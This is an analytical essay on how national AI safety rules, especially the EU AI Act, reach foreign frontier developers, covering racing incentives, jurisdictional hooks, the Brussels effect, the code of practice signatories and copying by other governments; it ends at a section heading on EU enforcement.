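# National AI safety rules and the foreign developers they do not bind

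## What a national safety floor can and cannot reach

Several governments now set a safety floor for the companies that build the most capable AI models, which is a legal minimum of safety work that every developer covered by the rule must do. California, for instance, makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Part of the case for such floors is that AI developers compete to be first, which gives each of them a reason to skimp on safety. But American, Chinese and European developers compete for many of the same customers, and no single legislature binds them all. A floor's effect on an international race depends on which developers the law can bind and how the others respond.

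### Two firms under one law

The racing effect is the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work to be first or cheaper. It can arise even between firms that would both rather be careful. Suppose two domestic firms each choose between thorough testing, which delays a release by some months, and thin testing. With invented payoffs, each earns 10 if both test thoroughly and 6 if both test thinly, because accidents and lost trust hurt the whole industry. If only one tests thoroughly, it releases late and earns 2, while its rival earns 8.

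Both firms do best when both test thoroughly. But if a firm thinks its rival will test thoroughly with probability p, it can expect 10p + 2(1 − p) from thorough testing and 8p + 6(1 − p) from thin testing, so thorough testing is better only if p is above two-thirds. Neither firm wants to cut testing, but both will if each sees a 40% chance that the other will.

A floor that binds both firms raises p, because each knows that the other must test thoroughly or break the law. Thorough testing then becomes the more profitable choice. But if undercutting a careful rival pays 12 instead of 8, thin testing pays better whatever the rival does, so reassurance is not enough and the floor needs a penalty. An expected fine above 2 makes thorough testing the better reply to a careful rival.

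In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, as the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. According to the University of Chicago's (2026) summary of the paper, they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The economists also infer that a company may call for regulation out of self-interest, since common rules spare it from having to match its rivals' shortcuts.

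Experience in older industries suggests that national safety rules can work. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make a company bear more of the cost of its own failures. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, drug regulators demand extensive testing before a product enters the market, and a foreign manufacturer must meet the same requirement to sell there.

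There is little direct evidence on the fear of being undercut. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize, but Unsafe choices raised the chance that the winner would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

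The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players took the Unsafe option about as often under the 60% ceiling as under the 90% one, and their measured taste for risk did not predict their choices. In an analysis the researchers devised afterwards, the opponent's last move did predict them. When the two players were level and a participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent was associated with roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of an Unsafe reply. Falling behind was also associated with more Unsafe play, but that finding is fragile because it was statistically significant in only one of the two full specifications. These are correlations from a short game with no regulator. They make the mechanism credible but don't measure how strong it is among real companies.

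Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its own position in these terms. It had once promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026 it gave up that unconditional promise. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

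The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it ties some commitments to its rivals' conduct. If it has strong evidence that every frontier competitor can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it can. A company that wants to move faster also has a motive to say its rivals leave it no choice. A safety floor that bound all its rivals would remove that excuse, as well as the fear of losing ground to less careful developers.

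### A rival outside the law

A national safety floor stops the two domestic firms from undercutting each other below the legal minimum, but it does not stop a foreign developer from going below it. Competition from abroad can lead the domestic firms to cut whatever safety work they did above the minimum, or to lobby for a lower minimum.

In a conversation at Davos in January 2026, published as a transcript by the World Economic Forum, the moderator suggested to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, that their companies could simply slow down. Amodei answered that they could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them was very hard to get. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the remaining competition would be "between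 me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". That confidence seems too optimistic, because there are other American developers and the two-firm example shows well-meaning rivals failing to work it out when nothing binds them. But his account does separate the domestic competition that a national safety floor could settle from the foreign competition that it could not.

Three things can happen once the unbound rival is in the picture.

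A national safety floor may stop domestic firms from undercutting one another while the foreign developer carries on as before. This is most likely where the foreign firm is well behind or sells to different customers, because the domestic firms then mainly watch each other. According to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), Hassabis put Chinese technology only months behind American technology, which makes Chinese developers hard for American firms to ignore.

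**Activity leaks abroad.** Leakage is the share of a rule's effect that is lost because activity or customers move to firms the rule does not bind. If a safety floor moved 100 business customers to better-tested models and 30 of them then switched to an unbound foreign supplier, leakage would be 30%. Economists have measured leakage in banking and carbon pricing. In AI policy, people more often cite it as a reason not to regulate at all. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race.

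Abiri replies that any lead is short-lived. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that sacrifices safety for speed gains very little. He adds that clear rules can attract investment and speed up development. But if rivals are that close, even a small delay at home could be enough to lose first place. Abiri has shown instead that first place may be worth less than its defenders think. Arbel and Tokson go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), denying that the contest with China is a race or that it is worth running.

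**The rule spreads.** Foreign firms or governments adopt the standard, so the floor extends beyond the territory of those who wrote it. This is usually called the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's institutions. In a de facto Brussels effect, foreign firms apply a jurisdiction's rules, typically the EU's, to what they sell elsewhere, though no law requires them to. In a de jure Brussels effect, other governments adopt laws modelled on the EU's. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use the phrase loosely, and he distinguishes both forms from a law that applies to companies outside the territory. A Chinese company that follows EU law for its EU customers is obeying a law that covers it, and the rule has spread only if the company treats customers in, for example, Brazil the same way.

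These outcomes can occur together. One foreign developer may comply while another takes the customers who want something cheaper.

### What brings a foreign developer under a law

The possible outcomes depend first on the jurisdictional hook, which is the fact that brings a developer under a law. Legislators can choose from five main hooks.

| Hook | Foreign developers it catches | Foreign developers it misses |
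|---|---|---|
| Place of business | Those with a subsidiary or laboratory in the country | Those that serve customers there from abroad |
| Place of training | Those that train models in the country's data centres | Those that train at home, even if they sell in the country |
| Sale | Any that offer a model in the territory, wherever they are | Those that sell only elsewhere, or have nothing on sale yet |
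| Use of outputs | Those whose systems run abroad but produce results that people in the territory use | Those whose results never reach the territory |
| Access to chips or cloud services | Those that need the country's chips or rent its servers | Those with enough hardware from other sources |

A law can reach foreign developers on several grounds at once. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task and go into many products. This rule is a condition of market access, since domestic and foreign sellers must both meet it. Article 2 also covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output is used in the Union. That clause is for cases where the software never enters Europe but its results do, as when a European firm has a contractor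 abroad run job applications through an AI tool. The clause refers to AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition has no territorial wording, so on paper it covers training in Shanghai as well as in San Francisco. New York's comparable law is limited to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". That limit may help it survive a constitutional challenge over burdens on trade between states, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the California, New York and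 Illinois laws as reaching any developer whose models people in those states can use, which would mean practically every major developer in the world. That reading does not settle whether a state could collect a penalty from a company with no office, staff or assets in the United States.

Unlike the other ways to reach a foreign developer, withholding chips does not require the developer's cooperation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats American export controls as already a de facto constraint on China's access to computing power. It notes that a country can also place duties on computing providers within its borders, which would cover a foreign developer renting servers there. But an embargo slows a foreign developer without setting a safety standard or giving it a reason to test more carefully. It might even make the developer less careful, since the experiment's players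 took more risks when they were behind.

To use chips to enforce safety rules abroad, a government would have to attach conditions to their sale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an American rule, withdrawn in May 2025, that tied chip access to verifiable compliance, and proposes chips with tamper-resistant modules that auditors could check wherever the chips ended up. The proposal would reach developers that sell nothing in the regulating country, but not those that can get good enough chips from another supplier. Harsher conditions would give developers more reason to look for one.

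### Whether a foreign developer complies

A hook gives a law its reach on paper. Whether a foreign developer then obeys is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let m be its yearly profit in the market, f the fine for breaking the rule, k the chance that the authorities exclude it from the market and fine it, and c the yearly cost of compliance. If it complies, it earns m − c. If it sells without complying, it loses m and pays f with probability k, so on average it earns m − k(m + f). Complying is the better choice when

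k(m + f) > c.

The inequality omits the option to leave the market and earn nothing there. A developer stays and complies only if m is also greater than c. The two cases below use invented figures, in millions of euros a year.

| | Large seller | Small seller |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the market, m | 200 | 5 |
| Fine, f | 60 | 15 |
| Chance of exclusion and fine, k | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of compliance, c | 80 | 80 |
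| k(m + f), to set against c | 130 | 10 |
| Result if it complies | 120 | −75 |
| Expected result if it sells without complying | 70 | −5 |
| Result if it leaves | 0 | 0 |

The large seller complies because its expected cost of punishment, 130, is more than the 80 it would spend on compliance. The small seller's expected cost of punishment is only 10, so it does not comply, and with these figures its best course is to leave. If the chance of enforcement, k, were one in ten instead of one in two, the small seller would do better to stay and ignore the rule, with an expected profit of 3. The large seller would also do better to ignore the rule if k fell below about 0.31. The small seller would not comply even if punishment were certain, because punishment would cost it only 20.

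"Small" here refers only to the developer's sales in one market. A company could have the best models in the world and hundreds of millions of users at home, and still have little business to lose in Europe. So a market-access condition may not influence the foreign rival that worries domestic firms most.

The cost c counts only the extra work that the rule demands. A developer that already does most of the testing, by choice or because its own government requires it, might face a c of 4 instead of 80, and then even the small seller would comply. This is one way the two Brussels effects reinforce each other. When a foreign government copies the rule, its developers have less extra work to do to sell in the market where the rule began.

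### One version or two

A foreign developer that complies must also decide whether to apply the rule worldwide or only in the market that requires it. It will apply the rule worldwide only if running two versions costs more than the lower standard would save elsewhere. If a second version costs €30 million a year (again an invented figure) and the lower standard would save €20 million, one compliant version for everyone is cheaper. If the lower standard would save €50 million, customers elsewhere will get a version built to that standard.

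In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call the single-version choice "non-differentiation". They build on the work of Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect" and set out five conditions for it. They argue that the cost of running two versions depends on how early in development the versions must diverge. If a rule affects something fundamental, a company may have to maintain two sets of technology side by side, which they call "early forking". Writing before the AI Act was final, they thought a de facto effect was likely for some products and requirements and unlikely for others.

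A safety rule that changes how a developer trains a general-purpose model is expensive to confine to one region, because the developer would have to train twice. A rule that requires a filter on the model's answers is easy to confine, since the developer can switch the filter off country by country. A testing requirement falls between the two. Once a company has checked a model for dangerous abilities, it has the results for every market, but it is not obliged to act on them where the law does not apply.

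The duties in a safety floor that are most likely to spread are those built deep into development, but these also tend to raise c, so fewer foreign developers will accept them in the first place.

### When the race is in the training

A rule that applies only when a model is sold may not affect the race to train models. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could therefore train a very capable model and keep it in-house without having any obligations for it under the Act during that time.

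How much a rule on sale influences developers depends on what they are racing for. If they want customers, a developer planning to sell in Europe has reason to start preparing its tests and records during training. Expected sales also fund the training. But at Davos, Amodei described a different goal, which is to make models good enough at coding and AI research to help build the next generation and so speed up later development. A company could reach that goal before it sold anything, and so before a rule on sale applied. In the same conversation, Hassabis wanted international minimum standards "for deployment", which would apply just as late.

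California's law applies earlier, requiring large developers to manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and to send the state summaries of their assessments, by default every three months. The state can enforce these duties most easily against companies with a presence there. If a foreign developer trains its models at home and sells nothing in America, California has no sales to block and probably no assets to seize. Of the five hooks, only the supply of chips and computing power is likely to work against such a developer.

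## The EU AI Act and American developers

The leading American AI developers sell in Europe, so rules on AI sold there apply to them. They also sell in much of the rest of the world, where until recently few laws dealt with frontier models, the most capable models of their time. If the EU's minimum safety requirements change what companies do outside Europe, these developers' conduct is the first place to look for evidence.

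Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers "wherever based", according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so OpenAI in San Francisco has the same duties for a model it offers in Paris as the French developer Mistral. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them adversarially, manage their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

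Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with €50 billion in yearly turnover would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion and might also lose access to the EU market. The 7% ceiling that press accounts often quote is for banned uses of AI.

### Bradford's conditions and frontier models

Anu Bradford's theory predicts when companies will apply EU rules to customers outside the EU. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) lists her five conditions: a market that firms want to enter, a regulator able to design and impose rules, rules stricter than those elsewhere, an "inelastic" target, and a product that is hard to split into regional versions.

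Market size is the easiest condition for a Brussels effect to grant. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) argues that large platforms are unlikely to give up the EU's hundreds of millions of consumers, who have considerable spending power. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) finds the effect weaker for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. Governments now want their own language models and treat AI as industrial policy, backed by subsidies and export controls. They therefore have a reason not to copy European law, but OpenAI and Google still have little reason to stop selling in Europe.

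The EU also has a fair claim to regulatory capacity. It has decades of experience with product safety law, and Almada notes that the AI Office, the Commission body in charge of general-purpose models, has hired legal and technical experts. But most of that experience is with products whose faults inspectors know how to look for, and developers of frontier models usually know more about them than the regulator. How well the EU can regulate these models will depend largely on how the AI Office uses its powers to demand information and impose fines.

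In February 2024, Almada and Radu counted the Act's duties for systemic-risk models among the few areas in which the EU was stricter than other jurisdictions. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have since passed rules for the largest models, so the EU is now less clearly stricter. A developer that meets the European standard has probably done most of what these other laws require. But if it applies one standard worldwide, the EU Act is no longer the only possible reason.

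Scholars use "inelastic" in two senses. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) uses it to mean that producers cannot easily move their business out of the regulator's reach. Frontier models fit this definition well, because a company that moves its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco remains within the EU's reach if it still sells in Paris. A developer also cannot easily avoid the stricter class. Almada and Radu point out that a company may declare its own system not to be high-risk, whereas a computing threshold or a Commission decision determines whether a model carries systemic risk.

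For Almada, the condition is that demand should not change much when the rules become stricter. The case is weaker here because some European customers may choose another supplier if compliance makes a model more expensive or delays its release.

Indivisibility is the condition most in doubt. Almada and Radu argue that training is so expensive that only a few companies can do it, and that most other firms build on those companies' models. Small firms therefore cannot make a separate European version of the underlying model, and even large ones may find it too costly. This argument is persuasive for rules that change how a model is trained, but much of what the Act requires does not affect training. A developer can send documents to the AI Office or delay its European launch without making a different model for Europe.

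The first four conditions largely explain why American developers would comply in Europe. Whether they also change their practices elsewhere depends mostly on the fifth condition, which varies by duty.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

When Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast in August 2022, the proposed Act mainly covered "high-risk" uses of AI, in fields such as medicine and employment. These uses made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was most likely where large multinationals sold the same product in many countries and would find a second version expensive. They expected less of an effect where markets were already regional.

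| Product or rule | Forecast in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, some worker-management and legal tools | Companies likely to apply EU rules elsewhere | Too early to test, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules |
| Credit scoring and many government systems | Less likely, because markets are regional | Too early to test, for the same reason |
| Foundation models (general-purpose models, in the Act's final wording) | Possible | The EU added direct duties, and most large American developers signed the code that explains them |
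| Notices that a user is dealing with AI | A modest chance | California has passed similar rules of its own |
| Copying by other governments | Likely for parts of the Act, and likelier in China than in the United States | Few close copies, with China on its own path |

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident in their forecast for high-risk products, but it has not yet been confirmed or refuted. Companies have little reason to redesign a hiring tool worldwide for rules that do not yet apply in Europe.

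Their predictions about foundation models have held up better. They expected developers to want the products that others built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. They also foresaw that legislators might add rules for the models themselves, which legislators did after ChatGPT made such models famous.

The forecast about governments looks weakest. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act because it had borrowed from EU law before, though they noted that it had already begun writing its own AI rules. Almada writes that China has largely taken its own approach, while American lawyers saw European influence in the AI law that Colorado adopted in 2024. Some of California's rules also have European counterparts. One requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and MoFo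 Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* finds a "striking resemblance" between such rules and the Act's transparency duties. The resemblance does not prove copying, and these rules concern chatbots and labels rather than safety duties for frontier models.

### Who signed the code of practice

The Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a code of practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which the Commission says will give them less paperwork and more legal certainty.

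*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a page the European Commission keeps up to date, lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller developers, many of them European. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Announcing the decision in July 2025, the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would damage innovation. It called the copyright provisions overreach.

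Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that month that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also argued it would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them. If the code does exceed the law, a company has a sensible reason to decline it and comply with the law alone. But Meta still has to comply with the law, and must do so without a route that the Commission has approved in advance.

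Meta's American rivals stayed on the list even though Meta, a large competitor, had refused the same commitments. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that a single holdout will make careful firms give up, but it is an imperfect test because the Act binds Meta too.

xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which of the three comes closest to setting a minimum safety standard for competing developers. It objected to the copyright and other requirements. This suggests that the leading developers do not find the safety chapter very burdensome, either because it requires little or because they were already doing much of what it requires.

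### Practices that came before the Act

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In these documents, the companies commit to testing their most capable models for dangerous abilities and to adding safeguards as those abilities grow.

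These frameworks cover a model wherever the company sells it, but they are poor evidence of a Brussels effect. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as a set of "state-of-the-art practices", which in 2025 were largely what these companies had already published. Some of the influence therefore went from the Californian companies to the EU.

xAI's risk framework is a better candidate for a change caused by the Act. The company released a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and published one in August, within weeks of signing the safety chapter. That timing is consistent with the Act's influence, but xAI had also promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and critics had been pressing it to deliver.

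The clearest additions are more modest: the code's standard form for documenting a model, and the Act's requirements for a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Companies can share the form with only the regulator and their European customers. Anyone in the world can read the summary without any further decision by the company.

An effect of the Act on safety practice would be easiest to identify if a developer had made a worldwide change after August 2025 that it had not already planned and that no other law required. But the European duties were more or less the only ones in force for just five months, until California's law took effect in January 2026. A worldwide safety plan published today could be a response to the Act, California's law, customers or the company's own fears.

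The Act is still useful to a company that was already careful, because a legal duty makes it harder to abandon a practice when competition intensifies and assures each signatory that its rivals have the same duty. But it protects only the practices the law requires. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had signed the full code, gave up its unconditional promise to pause development, a commitment that went beyond what the European rules required.

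### Delayed launches and European versions

If frontier products were truly indivisible, Europeans would get the same ones as everybody else on the same day. They often have not.

Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised privacy concerns. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones that year, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. That September, Meta released the Llama 3.2 models under a licence that did not allow companies and individuals based in the EU to use the versions that could process images. Meta had earlier said it would withhold such models because European regulation was unpredictable.

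These cases show that companies can divide an AI product by region. Delaying a release in one region is one of the easiest ways to do so, because it requires no second model. Companies can also license a downloadable model only for certain regions, although the licence does not stop people in Europe from obtaining the files.

The three launches are weaker evidence about the AI Act itself. Bard's delay was over privacy and came before the Act. Apple named a different law. Meta's complaint was more general, and the company was then in dispute with European privacy regulators over training on people's Facebook and Instagram posts. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services instead of applying the rules elsewhere. It names no companies, but the three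 launches fit the description.

A delay of this kind does little to slow an international race, because the developer keeps training its next model and selling the current one elsewhere while European customers wait. The delay might still improve safety everywhere if the company used the time for tests it would otherwise have skipped and applied the results for all its users. In the Bard case, Google added privacy controls and notices, which may matter to users but do not make a dangerous model safer.

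### Citing the Act and complying with it

The largest body of data on the Act's influence concerns ordinary companies, few of which develop frontier models. *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a Thomson Reuters Foundation project run with UNESCO, covers what 2,972 companies around the world disclosed about their use of AI. (Hajdari's Euronews article on the findings, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo*, gives the total as 2,973.) Of the companies that cite the Act, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU.

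Only 13% of the companies say they adhere to any AI governance framework, and 53% of those cite the Act. The 53% figure has been widely quoted, usually without the 13%.

| Group | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the data | 100% | 2,972 |
| Adhere to any named framework | 13% of all | 386 |
| Cite the EU AI Act | 53% of those with a framework, or 7% of all | 205 |
| Cite the Act and are based outside the EU | 47% of those citing it, or 3% of all | 96 |
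| Cite the Act and are based in the United States | 35% of the non-EU group, or 1% of all | 34 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages, so they are approximate. The report also gives a stray figure of 28.7% for the share of companies with a framework, which conflicts with its statement that nearly nine in ten have none.

The regional breakdown weakens the headline further. The data include 676 companies in Europe outside Britain, some of them Swiss or Norwegian, so the roughly 109 EU companies that cite the Act are at least 16% of the EU companies in the data. Outside the EU, the share is at most about 4%. EU companies are therefore at least about four times as likely to mention the law, as one would expect if its influence were mainly European.

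Hajdari's article also says that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. The data cannot support this, because the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the Act applies to it. An American software firm that sells an AI system in Germany has duties under Article 2, and may mention the Act for that reason alone.

A citation also doesn't show that a company complies. The Thomson Reuters Foundation used a language model to search annual reports, policies and websites for explicit statements. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. This is a reasonable way to find out what firms say about themselves, but it doesn't involve inspecting their AI systems. A bank can easily write that it follows the Act to please investors.

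Far fewer companies report practices that take more work. Across the whole sample, 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems, and 2.7% report a formal register of their AI models. Some companies may do these things without disclosing them, so low disclosure doesn't prove non-compliance either.

The foundation's explanation for the 47% is still plausible. The foundation suggests that companies in supply chains linked to the EU meet the Act's requirements from the start to avoid expensive changes later. American IT firms are the most visible example, and about one in five of those in the data refer to the Act. But most of the companies surveyed buy or adapt AI, so their disclosures provide almost no evidence about whether the few firms racing to build frontier models have become more careful.

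### Objections to exporting the Act

Almada and Radu worry that if the Act does spread, some harms to fundamental rights will be neglected. The EU has no general power to legislate on those rights, so it based the Act largely on its power to regulate the single market and wrote much of it as product safety law. Product safety law treats risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, a formula that doesn't fit some harms to rights, such as many small intrusions that add up to a large one. Companies and their customers may neglect these harms if they take EU compliance as proof that a system is acceptable, and governments that copy the Act would copy the same gap. Almada and Radu add that the EU pushed the Council of Europe, a separate human rights body with 46 members, to bring its AI convention into line with the Act, which made it harder for the convention to fill the gap.

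This argument is strong for hiring or policing tools but weaker for frontier safety, where the main worry is a severe accident or misuse. There, probability and severity are the right things to ask about, even if nobody can estimate them well. Almada and Radu think governments are less likely than companies to reproduce the problem, because most countries can pass rights laws that the EU cannot. Part of their worry still applies to frontier safety, since a developer may come to treat the code as the definition of enough safety and stop there, when the next model needs more.

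ITIF, a Washington think tank, describes the spread of EU digital rules as "regulatory imperialism" in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*. It argues that poorer countries adopt these rules to keep access to European trade, although they had no say in them and lack the regulators and lawyers to apply them. Their own firms then bear costs that large Western competitors can absorb more easily.

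ITIF's evidence comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It cites a study that attributes a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output and a 7.8% fall in Indonesia's to restrictions on data between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR took effect only in 2018, so copying it can explain little of those declines. ITIF also cites evidence that digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries whose privacy laws the EU recognised as adequate, which suggests that alignment can benefit countries that gain recognition. But of the 16 adequacy decisions in force, ITIF counts only Argentina's and Uruguay's as going to the Global South.

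The analogy is weaker still for general-purpose models. The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision, and its systemic-risk duties apply to companies that can afford enormous training runs, very few of which are in poorer countries. Users in Kenya might benefit from tests that an American developer carried out for the European market, at no cost to Kenya's regulators. ITIF has a stronger case against copying the rules for high-risk systems, because those would apply to local hospitals, banks and start-ups.

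The most recent objection is that the EU is backing away from its own rules. In May 2026 it agreed on a package of amendments, the AI Act Omnibus, that postponed the high-risk rules due that August. Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Ratchet* (2026) describes the package as part of a programme of ten "simplification" laws, driven by worries about competitiveness and by American trade pressure, and concludes that the Brussels effect has reversed. That is a foresight firm's reading of an early signal, but the mechanism makes sense. Companies that have seen one deadline postponed will think the next is less likely to be enforced, and may also decide that lobbying is cheaper than compliance. Foreign legislators have less reason to adopt rules that the EU itself is postponing.

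The postponement did not suspend the duties that matter most to frontier developers, which had applied since August 2025. Even Shaping Tomorrow grants that, by consensus, the law's structure is intact. Delay was also defensible on practical grounds, because the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late, and rules that nobody knows how to follow are unlikely to spread. The Omnibus therefore weakens the claim that EU rules only get stricter and makes copying them less attractive, but it does not give OpenAI or Google any new permission to skip safety tests.

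### Whether other governments have copied the model duties

Few governments have copied the Act as a whole. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the transatlantic think tank CEPA, found two laws in Peru that resembled the Act and similar bills then stalled in the legislatures of Canada and Brazil. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and Switzerland had chosen lighter or more piecemeal approaches. The article's explanations include the Act's complexity and the cost of assessing a product before it goes on sale.

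The duties for general-purpose models have spread even less outside the EU. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but this reflects legal integration more than persuasion, because as a member of the European Economic Area it routinely adopts the EU's single-market laws.

Among legislatures independent of the EU, South Korea's has come closest to adopting a similar law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and like the EU's, it uses a computing threshold to identify the largest models. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations may have to plan for risks and protect users throughout a system's life. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) shows that the rest of the Act is much lighter than the EU's, with a simpler classification and most obligations reserved for "high-impact"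 uses.

The Korean threshold is ten times the European one, and when the law took effect the government believed that no existing model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which CEPA converts to about €21,000. An American developer would hardly notice that sum and would have more reason to care about Korean customers and orders to fix a product. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US government's International Trade Administration, advises American companies to check their compliance before they launch.

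Vietnam nearly adopted duties like the EU's. Its 2025 draft set basic obligations for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's Draft AI Law* likened them to the EU's provisions. The law that the National Assembly passed in December 2025 instead bases risk-management duties on whether an AI system's risk is high, medium or low, according to the official translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). General-purpose models appear in the law's chapter on infrastructure and sovereignty, as something for the state to fund and develop.

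Vietnamese legislators also dropped fines based on revenue, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025). MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* concludes that Vietnam borrowed the European structure and vocabulary without the institutions behind them.

Both countries fit Crum's account better than Bradford's. Crum expects governments facing an uncertain technology to watch one another and adopt the parts of each other's rules that suit them, with no single rule-setter. This may still raise standards, but a developer cannot be sure that its rivals abroad will face the same duties.

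Governments may also see little to gain from copying this part of the Act. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies' worldwide compliance to encourage other countries to pass similar laws, since these would then add little to the companies' costs. Worldwide compliance could equally discourage imitation, because a country with no frontier developer of its own can rely on the EU and California to require the tests, use the tested models, and avoid a dispute with the US government over rules for American companies.

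## The first EU enforcement and models not yet on sale

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its first big inquiry, into OpenAI and Anthropic, concerns events that happened while the companies were testing models. The duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, so lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has authority over what happened during testing.

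### What the Commission can do

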